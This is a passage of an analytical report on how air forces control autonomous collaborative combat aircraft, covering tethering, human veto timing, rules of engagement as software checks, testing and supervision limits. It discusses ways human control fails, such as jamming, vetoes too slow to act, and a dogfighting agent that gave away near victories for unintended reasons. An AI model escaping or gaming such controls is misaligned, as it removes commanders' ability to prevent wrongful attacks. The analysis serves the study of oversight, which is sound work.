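| Hunting enemy fighters and suppressing air defences | Pilot | The situation changes too fast for a distant staff |
| Defending an area against aircraft and missiles | Air defence commander, on the ground or in a radar aircraft | CCAs must fit in with missiles fired from land and ships |
| Striking supply lines | Command centre | Attacks need careful target selection and timing |
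| Searching an area for moving ground targets | Pilot | Nobody knows in advance where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in battle | Controller on the ground with the troops | The controller follows the ground battle most closely |

The hardest case is when pilots and their command centre want the same CCAs. CSIS describes F-35s and CCAs hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns that an enemy squadron is heading for a valuable aircraft, such as a tanker, hundreds of miles away. The centre sends the CCAs to protect it and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. CSIS uses this example to show the value of central control, but the F-35 pilots would lose their missile carriers and decoys partway through a fight they had planned around them. A CCA flying at 250 metres per second would also need more than half an hour to cover 300 miles, so the move helps only if the warning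 comes early. Before crews rely on CCAs, air forces need to decide who may reassign them and how late in a mission they may do so.

CSIS's recommendations are reasonable, but they come from argument and history, without anyone playing the opponent or comparing the two arrangements in a simulator. The scenario also assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space and cyberspace after a month of war. This assumption favours the command centre, because its orders travel much farther than a pilot's and depend more on satellites or relays.

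### How long is the tether?

Tethered operation means flying an uncrewed aircraft only while it has a working link to a nearby human controller. Browne and colleagues write that in early 2023 Air Force leaders wanted CCAs that could fight "untethered" while the enemy jammed their communications, but by late 2024 the leaders wanted tight control over a direct link.

In March 2023 Major General Scott Jobe, who oversaw plans at Air Combat Command, said that some collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) would fly close to a fighter, while others would operate elsewhere or coordinate directly with one another, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for 'tethered' and 'untethered' CCA drone operations*. The Air Force had not yet decided what a CCA should do after losing its link. Major General Evan Dertien, who ran the Air Force Test Center, said the possibilities included returning home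 and moving to re-establish contact.

The two positions differ most on armed aircraft that have lost contact. Jobe expected mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy to keep a CCA useful in the fight. In September 2024, Frank Kendall said that armed CCAs needed "tight control", including a line-of-sight link. He said a CCA that lost communications should return to base by default, and acknowledged that this would take it out of the fight (Breaking Defense, *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control*, 2024).

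Line of sight can still be a long way. For two aircraft at heights *h₁* and *h₂* in metres, the curve of the Earth limits a radio link to roughly

distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The controller of an autonomous aircraft need not be in a nearby fighter. Two jets at 10,000 metres could in principle communicate by line-of-sight radio across 820 kilometres, or about 480 if one drops to 300 metres, though transmitter power and jamming will usually reduce that range.

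The best objection to tethering is that the controlling aircraft becomes the obvious target. If two fighters each control four CCAs, an enemy who shoots down one fighter removes five of the ten aircraft. With eight CCAs per fighter, one hit removes nine. Browne and colleagues warn that the incentive to attack the controlling aircraft grows with every drone its pilot controls, and Kendall said in the same 2024 remarks that the service was considering more than the three to five it had first planned. The enemy would first have to identify the controlling aircraft, although its radio transmissions might reveal it.

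The obvious remedy is for someone else to take control of the CCAs. Brown had already raised the possibility of controlling them from a KC-46 tanker or an E-7 radar aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, then commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use CCAs, told the AFA panel that dozens of people might direct one aircraft over the course of a day. If the handover works, a formation that loses a fighter is without that fighter's four CCAs for only a few moments. But the surviving pilot then has to manage eight CCAs in the middle of a fight, which may be more than one person can handle. A tanker or radar aircraft has room for dedicated operators, but it is large and easy to detect, and it has to stay far enough back to survive.

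Handovers do not help if the enemy jams the link. Under Kendall's default, an enemy could send a whole group of CCAs home by jamming the link for a few minutes, without firing a missile. An aircraft that held its fire and tried to reconnect before leaving would be harder to drive off this way, but it would be exposed while it waited.

By 2026 the Air Force was describing control more broadly. After the July missile shot, it said that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". Taken literally, this rules out the more independent flying that Jobe described, but the human could be almost anywhere. Together with Jensen's account, it suggests that the service now wants a CCA to stay under human command while passing from one controller to another. It is less clear whether Kendall's return-to-base rule survived his departure in January 2025. That rule matters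 when an aircraft has lost its link, and "at all times" cannot apply in that case.

### How many flights in a day?

Uncrewed aircraft could also raise the tempo of a campaign by flying more often. Jensen pointed out that an autonomous system needs no food, crew rest or proficiency training, and he thought CCAs would be most valuable where the force lacks tempo.

A base can launch only as many flights as its tightest constraint allows. At a hypothetical base with 24 jets, each flight lasts three hours and mechanics need another three to refuel, rearm and check the aircraft, so each jet can fly four times a day.

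| What limits the base | Most flights per day |
|---|---|
| 30 pilots, each flying twice | 60 |
| 24 jets, each flying four times | 96 |
| Same jets, with the runway closed for a third of the day | 64 |
| 50 missiles delivered a day, one used per flight | 50 |

If the jets need no pilots, the limit rises from 60 flights a day to 96. Nearly all of that gain disappears if the enemy keeps cratering the runway. Once the base has used up its stock of missiles, the crewed and uncrewed fleets both fly 50 times a day. Real jets also break down, which lowers the limit of 96 and makes mechanics and spare parts more important.

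The saving may be larger in peacetime. Fighter pilots have to fly regularly to keep their skills, which uses fuel and wears out the aircraft. A CCA's software does not degrade without practice, so the aircraft can stay on the ground for long periods. The service is setting up a unit at Beale Air Force Base in California to keep CCAs ready to fly at short notice, according to DefenseScoop's *Wilsbach* (2025). Some training flights will still be necessary because the people who command, maintain and fly beside the CCAs need practice with them.

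Basing may change as well. General Wilsbach told senators in October 2025 that the Air Force was considering giving CCAs their own squadrons, and by February Jensen was calling them "autonomous fighter squadrons". Helfrich said they would not have to share airfields with crewed jets. Spreading them out gives an enemy more targets to find, but it also means delivering fuel, missiles and mechanics to more places. The MQ-28 took part in an early trial of this kind of operation at Valiant Shield, using a temporary site for refuelling and rearming aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Logistics While Under Attack* reports that a Mitchell Institute workshop on supplying CCAs under attack found no simple answer. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the US Army has suggested drones that take off vertically and so need no runway, but both types now in production use one.

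The CCAs' limited range makes the basing problem harder. Trevithick and Altman note that neither American type can refuel in the air, and that the CCAs traveled about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag. If the four aircraft made that trip without landing, a CCA based on Guam could probably reach Taiwan, about 1,700 miles away, but not get back. A crewed fighter can make the round trip by refueling from tankers. CCAs would therefore have to operate from bases closer to China, where more Chinese missiles could hit the runways.

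The speed of target approval also limits what an air force gains by flying more often. In the tasking cycle that CSIS describes, a commander sets objectives, staff propose and rank targets, and the commander approves a list. Planners then match weapons to targets and issue a daily order, crews fly the missions, and staff assess the results. A cycle commonly takes about three days, and several run at once. If this process yields 100 approved targets a day, a force able to strike 150 will still strike only 100. This limit affects planned attacks on ground targets much more than air patrols, whose crews respond to whatever appears, within their rules of engagement. CSIS thinks the whole process will need to be redesigned, which may take longer than building the aircraft.

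### What air forces have actually adopted

Doctrine is the guidance that a service formally adopts on how its forces should fight. Very little of what this section describes is doctrine yet. The CSIS study and the Mitchell Institute's papers are outside proposals, and Browne and colleagues' article is a critique. Kendall's rule was a statement that carried authority while he was the civilian head of the Air Force, but it was not doctrine either.

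The adopted principles are older and more general. CSIS summarises Air Force doctrine as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Roughly, one commander sets priorities, several headquarters or aircraft direct the forces, and the people doing the fighting choose how to carry out their tasks. The Marine Corps, which has its own fighters, similarly uses centralised command and decentralised control in air defence. The Air Force also issued a doctrine note on artificial intelligence in 2025, but it gives general guidance on AI across the service and doesn't cover tactics such as where an F-22 pilot should position four CCAs.

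Britain's Royal Air Force has gone further by making acceptable loss an official planning category, though in a strategy rather than in doctrine. Its 2024 strategy for uncrewed aircraft classes them as disposable, attritable or survivable, according to how readily a commander can accept losing them. The first aircraft it brought into service under this approach, in 2025, was StormShroud, a small drone that jams radars to protect crewed fighters. The American programme has instead put air-to-air missiles first.

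Tethered CCAs fit existing American principles fairly well because the pilot at the front still decides how to carry out the task, and the CCAs extend what that pilot can do. Untethered CCAs would depart further from those principles, because "decentralised execution" relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and can tell when an order no longer makes sense. CSIS wants designers to build this understanding into algorithms. Nobody has shown that an agent has it, and there has been little testing for it so far.

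The detailed tactics are at an even earlier stage. Jensen said in February that his unit had "whiteboard ideas" it still had to prove. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes an exercise the unit ran with the YFQ-44A in April to help develop tactics and procedures. General David Epperson, who commanded the Air Force Warfare Center, warned the AFA panel against starting from the familiar four-jet formation and replacing three of the pilots.

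These tactics may change soon after they are written, because many of them will be software. In February a YFQ-44A switched from one supplier's mission software to another's during a single flight. Jensen hopes crews will one day report a fault after landing and have a corrected version the next morning, though he admits this may be some way off. The pilots flying beside the CCA would then have to learn that morning what it does differently, and Epperson said the Air Force was still working out how to train them for this.

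## What does meaningful control require when decisions take seconds?

The US Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from a CCA. Whether that amounts to control depends on what the operator knows and how much time they have to change the outcome. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have tried to define how much human involvement is enough, and they disagree most over whether someone must be watching when the weapon fires.

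### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack. It began from two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject: a machine that applies force with no human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding why. In 2016 the group listed what control would need: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, and a way to hold people accountable.

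Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes building rules around the target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that makes a weapon treat something as a target. A profile for air combat might combine speed, height, radar emissions and the lack of a transponder reply. If an officer approves that profile without realising that an airliner with a faulty transponder could match it, the officer has little control over what the weapon attacks.

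The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to attack fighters but spare airliners, the system must change its behaviour when the contact turns out to be an airliner. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

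Neither condition requires anyone to be present. A supervisor ready to press the button fails the second if they don't understand what the software is doing, while an unattended system could in principle meet both. Lockheed's dogfighting agent had trouble meeting the first because it gave away near victories for reasons its designers never intended, a fault that a person watching it would not have removed.

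A definition of meaningful control can also be too strict to be useful. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warn that a standard soldiers have rarely met with ordinary weapons would reveal little about what autonomy changes. They ask for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and tested weapons with trained operators.

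### The American standard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "meaningful control". Scharre (2023) reproduces the revised text with commentary.

A commander who studies the situation and sends an aircraft into an area has exercised judgement, even if nobody can control the aircraft afterwards. American diplomats told the UN expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that it need not involve manual control. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, but it does require senior officials to review most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, once before development and again before fielding.

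The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon can skip this review if it has no autonomous mode, so the Air Force's preference for calling CCAs "semi-autonomous" has practical consequences. The 2012 edition also barred uncrewed aircraft carrying semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets after losing contact.

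The directive appears unchanged through 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 still cited the edition of 25 January 2023, and there is no public sign of a replacement since. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

The politics around the directive have changed more than its wording. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let it use the company's AI products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a military can reject a supplier's limits and keep its own, although the Pentagon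 can rewrite its own limits at any time.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law applies to an attack whether a person or a machine carries it out. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to check the target and take practical steps to spare civilians.

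In air combat, distinction is usually the hardest of these duties, because a radar contact that does not identify itself may be an airliner. Proportionality matters less when the target is a fighter over open sea than in an attack on a city, because few civilians are nearby, although falling missiles and wreckage can still hit people.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be struck is of that kind. People can decide in advance that enemy fighters are lawful targets, but they can't confirm that a contact is an enemy fighter before it appears.

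The rule that Sari analyses comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, and states wrote the rule mainly to protect people on the ground. For fighting in the air and at sea, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions", which according to the standard commentary is slightly less demanding than the "everything feasible" required elsewhere in the article. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined the protocol, though customary law still binds them. An air force could therefore argue that it has to do somewhat less checking in a dogfight than in a bombing raid, but not that it can skip checking altogether.

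### What states agreed in 2026

Since the mid-2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the group describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

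According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair understood that wording to depend on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A jet whose software could choose and attack a crewed aircraft by itself would therefore seem to count, even if its air force always required approval. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the machine picks.

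States agreed less about control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft paragraph that called for a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements. It also called for a rule that only humans may change the mission's parameters. It is unclear how much of the paragraph survived the last night of talks. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays anonymous accounts that American and Russian diplomats got a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation removed in the final 15 hours. Austria also complained of important deletions. The chair's later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, still lists a requirement for control and human judgement.

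Governments that accept the same wording on control interpret it differently. Türkiye stated on the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control.

The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions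 had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 without committing to make it binding.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a deal. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, but probably without most of the countries that build these aircraft. For at least the next two years, control over air-combat software will depend on existing law and on what each air force decides.

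### When is a veto real?

One requirement does not depend on anyone's definition. A person who is supposed to stop an attack has to notice what the machine is about to do, understand it, decide, and get an order to the aircraft, all before the last moment at which the order can work:

notice + understand + decide + transmit < time remaining

For guns and most short-range missiles, the last moment is the instant of firing. The table applies the test using assumed human response times, the distances and speeds from the earlier comparison of engagements, and an assumed two-second warning from the software before it fires a short-range missile.

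| Attack | Notice | Understand and decide | Transmit | Total needed | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun pass | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Short-range missile | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.1 s | 3.1 s | 2 s |
| Long-range missile, launched at 40 km | 2 s | 20 s | 1 s | 23 s | 33 s |

The supervisor has no real veto in the gun pass. Even if they understood the situation at once, half a second to notice and half a second to react would leave almost no time to intervene.

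At short range, whether a supervisor can veto a launch depends on when the software shows its plan. If it marks the target when the aircraft begins its turn, six seconds before launch instead of two, a supervisor who needs three seconds has time to object. The display's designers can thus give supervisors a veto or take it away without changing the weapon.

At long range, the supervisor can veto in time, with only ten seconds to spare. If the order had to wait a full 12-second cycle on Link 16, it would arrive a second too late. If two contacts appeared together and the supervisor assessed them one after the other, the second contact would take 43 seconds. Someone directing four CCAs could therefore lose the ability to veto because the fight got busy. A missile that accepted an abort order in flight would allow up to half a minute more, but air forces say little about which missiles do.

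The consequences also depend on what the aircraft does if the operator doesn't respond in time. With a human on the loop, the aircraft fires unless the operator stops it, while with a human in the loop, it holds fire until the operator approves. An operator who is too slow to approve loses the chance to fire, and possibly the aircraft. Requiring approval is therefore safer for bystanders, but it gives the operator a reason to approve before understanding the decision.

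The test could help with a legal proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) for "if-then" rules that set the required form of human control according to the mission, the location and how the weapon works. They adapt Noel Sharkey's scale, which runs from a person who deliberates about each target to a machine that attacks with nobody involved. At one level, the machine selects the target and a person has limited time to veto. A rule could allow that arrangement for long-range shots and forbid it for gun attacks, where the person would have too little time to use the veto.

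### The Patriot shootdowns

Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired after the battery sent a transponder query and got no answer.

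A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, more than twice what the long-range case in the table requires. They had enough time but misunderstood what they were seeing. They were fully trained, but mostly on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. Their battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so they had little chance to check the track against anyone else's data.

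On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot crews saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. In this case, anyone checking the log afterwards could have found a human order before the launch, but the commander had misunderstood what that order would do.

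The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew could not check every track, but in 2003 there were far more friendly aircraft in the air than Iraqi missiles.

### The Vincennes

Relying less on software for these decisions would not necessarily prevent fatal mistakes. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. People assessed the contact, and the captain decided to fire.

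The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One also linked it to a military transponder signal, which had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the incident.

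Software that compared the recorded height with the reported descent would have caught one of these errors. But people got it right as well, including the captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, who had judged that the aircraft was no threat.

The case of Flight 655 also weakens a common argument for starting with autonomy in the air, which is that civilians there are rare or easy to identify. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes air defence in this way. Civilians are rarer there than in a city, but a crew under pressure mistook Flight 655 for a fighter even though it was flying a scheduled route and transmitting a civilian code.

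### Who trusts the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to accept good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for both.

In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as a person or an AI, and how well tested it was described as being. They also asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

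People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and more confident descriptions of the adviser also made people more willing to switch their answers.

The middle group is the worrying one for air forces, because a short course might make a sceptical operator too trusting. The experiment can't show whether this happens, since it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public who were not under attack and whose mistakes put nobody at risk. Professionals might do better because of experience or worse because of fear, and the Patriot crews' experience suggests that professional training can also teach too much trust.

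### Does approving limits beforehand count?

If a gun pass is too short for a veto, the remaining way to control it is to decide in advance what the aircraft may attack, where and for how long. Supporters of this approach point out that armed forces already accept it with radar-guided missiles, which home in by themselves at the end of their flight. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) uses the example of the Israeli Harpy, which can circle over an area, search for radar signals that match its library and dive on a radar that no person has picked out. Approving limits in advance also gives a commander time to think, consult a lawyer and check a map of the airline routes.

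The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) starts from the main objection, that a person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot know who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC concludes from this that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is possible only within strict limits on targets, area and duration.

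Sari thinks that this asks for something impossible. If verification includes confirming the particular object, and that object appears only after activation, the user cannot complete verification beforehand. Either the machine does some of the verifying or nobody may use such weapons, a conclusion that the ICRC does not draw. He sees three options. The system can return the decision to a person, do the assessment itself, or break off whenever an attack would need a judgement that it can't make. Returning the decision to a person is too slow in a dogfight. Breaking off requires the least from the software, but an opponent who learned what triggers it could use it to escape.

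Sari has the stronger argument about timing, but the ICRC's limits are still useful because they reduce how much the machine has to verify. Suppose six airliners or friendly aircraft cross a box of airspace every hour, and an agent mistakes one in 100 of them for an enemy. If a commander approves attacks in the box for half an hour, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 3%. Over 23 such missions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack passes 50%. If the approval lasts ten seconds, the chance per mission is about one in 6,000.

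The limits do not make the agent any better at telling aircraft apart. iPRAW, an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, made this point about "boxed autonomy" in 2019, arguing that a box can contain the effects of a weapon's mistakes but does not make the weapon more predictable. Lawyers also dispute how broad an approval can be. The law requires an attack to be directed at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute, notes disagreement over whether a whole class of targets can count as one.

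Even campaigners such as Human Rights Watch (2025) agree that absolute human control is not required, though the group complains that diplomats use "direct" and "indirect" control without defining them. A workable test would be whether the person who set the limits would have approved each attack they allow, had there been time to ask. Permission to attack four fighters that a radar aircraft has tracked from an enemy airfield would usually pass if it applied only over the sea and for the next five minutes. Permission to attack "anything hostile" for half an hour would not, because the commander has left the meaning of "hostile" to the software.

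The objection about responsibility is harder to answer with tighter limits. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He reasoned that the programmers warned it might act unpredictably, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Governments tend to reply that the person who sends the weapon is responsible. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation at the September talks wanted to keep the reference to human control partly because it helps to settle who is legally responsible.

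That reply works well when a commander has been reckless, for instance by approving a box that an airline route crosses, but less well when the limits were sensible and the agent failed in a way that no test had revealed. There might then be no war crime, since war crimes usually require intent, although the state could still owe compensation. The same gap exists when people decide. The Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655, and the United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. But investigators could ask the Vincennes's crew what they had believed and why. An agent trained by trial and error may leave a complete record of its sensor data but no comparable account of its reasons.

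Operators may also be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. An operator with 1.3 seconds to veto a gun attack would be in that position, formally responsible for a shot that no human could have stopped.

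## By what methods can commanders keep control?

Commanders exercise much of their control over an autonomous aircraft before take-off. For example, they can decide in advance whether it may make gun attacks, because a supervisor may not have time to veto one during the flight. Every method of control either takes time or reduces the chances to shoot, and none is reliable enough to use alone.

### Limits in the order

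The simplest method is to limit where and for how long the aircraft may fly, what it may attack and how many missiles it may fire. Software can check position, time and missile count almost instantly. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires that a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further operator input before continuing.

The limit on shots gets less attention than the others but may do the most good. Suppose four aircraft carry two missiles each, and a fault in their shared software makes them identify friendly jets as hostile. They could fire all eight missiles at friendly jets before anyone intervened. An order requiring a new human review after every two missiles the patrol fires would cap that number at two. The drawback is that a patrol facing six real enemies would also have to stop for review after its second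 shot.

Limits also go out of date. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, imagines a patrol area that loses one corner during a mission. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, but an agent has far more options and may cut across the area in a way nobody planned. Search thinks the response under current guidance would be a change at Air Force level, an amendment to the aircraft's manual, or nothing.

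### Rules of engagement as software checks

A rule such as "attack only aircraft that two independent sources identify as hostile" is clear enough for a pilot, but a programmer has to define every term. The software might require that the contact has not answered a transponder query, that a radar aircraft tracked it from an enemy airfield, and that its reported position is less than five seconds old. If any of these conditions is not met, the safe default is to hold fire.

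"Independent" is the hardest word to translate. If each of two sources misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 100 as an enemy, and their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same friend only once in 10,000 cases. If both take their data from the same mistaken track, the rate stays at one in 100. Requiring both sources to agree also means that the patrol loses some legitimate shots and spends time waiting for evidence. If each source recognises 90% of real enemies, and their errors are again unrelated, both will recognise the same enemy only 81% of the time.

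Some rules need judgement. Software can determine fairly well whether firing would be self-defence when a missile is approaching, but much less well when an aircraft is only flying aggressively. In those cases, programmers can block the shot until a person decides. A rule mistranslated into code is more dangerous than one left untranslated, because the software will apply the mistake every time and the officer who wrote the original rule may never see it. A sensible precaution is to test the finished checks on past disasters, such as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, to see whether they would have blocked the shot.

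### Testing before the first mission

Under the CCA programme, manufacturers test the aircraft first, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base independently repeat the tests, and the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis tries the aircraft in operational conditions, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*.

Testers cannot try every situation an agent might face. Ten conditions, such as weather, jamming and the number of opponents, with three settings each, produce 59,049 combinations. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without a single failure, which is easy in a simulator but close to impossible in the air.

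Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that more simulation cannot guarantee safety, because simulations sample a finite number of encounters and a neural network can behave unpredictably between them. Julian's method instead calculates bounds on the network's output over whole ranges of inputs, then works out every way an encounter could develop within those bounds. It suits a collision-avoidance program, which gives simple advice. Applying it to a dogfighting agent would be much harder, because the agent has more inputs and its opponent is trying to create a situation nobody analysed.

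### Search and the wrong turn

In flight, a commander can delegate some tasks and keep others. For example, an agent might choose its own height and speed but need permission to fire or leave its area. Delegation saves time because the agent doesn't have to request permission. It fails when people misunderstand what they have delegated, as happened in 2003, when the Patriot commander's order to ready the launchers led to a missile launch.

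Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. In autumn 2025 his job was to override the agent if necessary. On the first live flight with the autonomy software, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside a defined area and work out which way to turn to stay there. An ordinary autopilot could have done this by following fixed rules. When the aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn", he commanded it onto a heading the team had planned, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision.

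He argues that operators should not override an agent just because it does something odd. An air force buys agents because they find solutions people did not think of, so an operator who cancels every surprise might as well fly a remote-controlled drone. He wants one manual for supervising agents on all the aircraft that carry them. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, based on measured probabilities. An agent may switch easily between missions that might challenge a pilot with 20 years in only one of them, but have trouble when its patrol area is no longer a rectangle.

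A probability alone does not tell the operator what to do, however. Let *p* be the probability that a surprising manoeuvre is a mistake, *C* the harm if a mistake continues, and *B* the benefit lost by cancelling a good manoeuvre. Overriding is the better choice when

p × C > (1 − p) × B

If a mistake could cause a collision and *C* is 100 times *B*, the operator should override once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1%. If the aircraft is alone over the sea and *C* equals *B*, the threshold is 50%. Search's intervention is therefore consistent with his argument. He was right to step in quickly because the aircraft was near others and on its first flight, with no track record. On a distant patrol, it might be reasonable to let the same turn continue.

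The weak point is the number *p*. Search acknowledges that operators must ask how closely training conditions, including the quality of the sensor data, match live ones, and that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not protect an agent from a bug in its latest update. An enemy will also try to create conditions in which nobody has measured *p*.

### Asking for consent in time

*Search* predicts that people will keep control of target selection and weapon release even if agents one day fly the whole mission, from engine start to the return home. Commanders keep the most control when each consent covers one contact, one missile and a short period. Requiring consent need not slow the attack much if the software sends the request early. Two jets closing at 600 metres per second take 33 seconds to go from 60 to 40 kilometres apart. If the request arrives at 60 kilometres and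 the aircraft would not fire until 40, a supervisor who answers within 33 seconds does not delay the shot.

An approval given early can become outdated, so the software should cancel it if the contact answers a transponder query, turns for home or merges with another track on the radar.

Before asking for approval, the software can also check whether the supervisor has time to answer. If a decision needs 23 seconds and only 10 remain, a request would only distract the supervisor from questions they could still answer. The aircraft should instead follow its preset rule and report what it did. This check depends on an estimate of how fast people respond, and a tired supervisor will be slower than the estimate. Approval can also become a habit, and a supervisor who has approved 50 correct requests in a row may not look closely at the next one.

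### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Search says the number of drones he can fly at once depends on the task. He can fly only one if he is landing it with a joystick, but "potentially hundreds" if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time to give only one instruction every five minutes, so Search wants the manual to treat the operator's attention as one of the agent's inputs, like a sensor that can drop out.

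Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). If a machine needs a person's attention for *I* seconds and then works acceptably alone for *N* seconds, one person can handle at most

(N + I) / I machines

One person can supervise at most 30 patrolling aircraft if each needs ten seconds of attention every five minutes. If those aircraft get into a fight and each needs 20 seconds of attention every 50 seconds, the limit falls to two.

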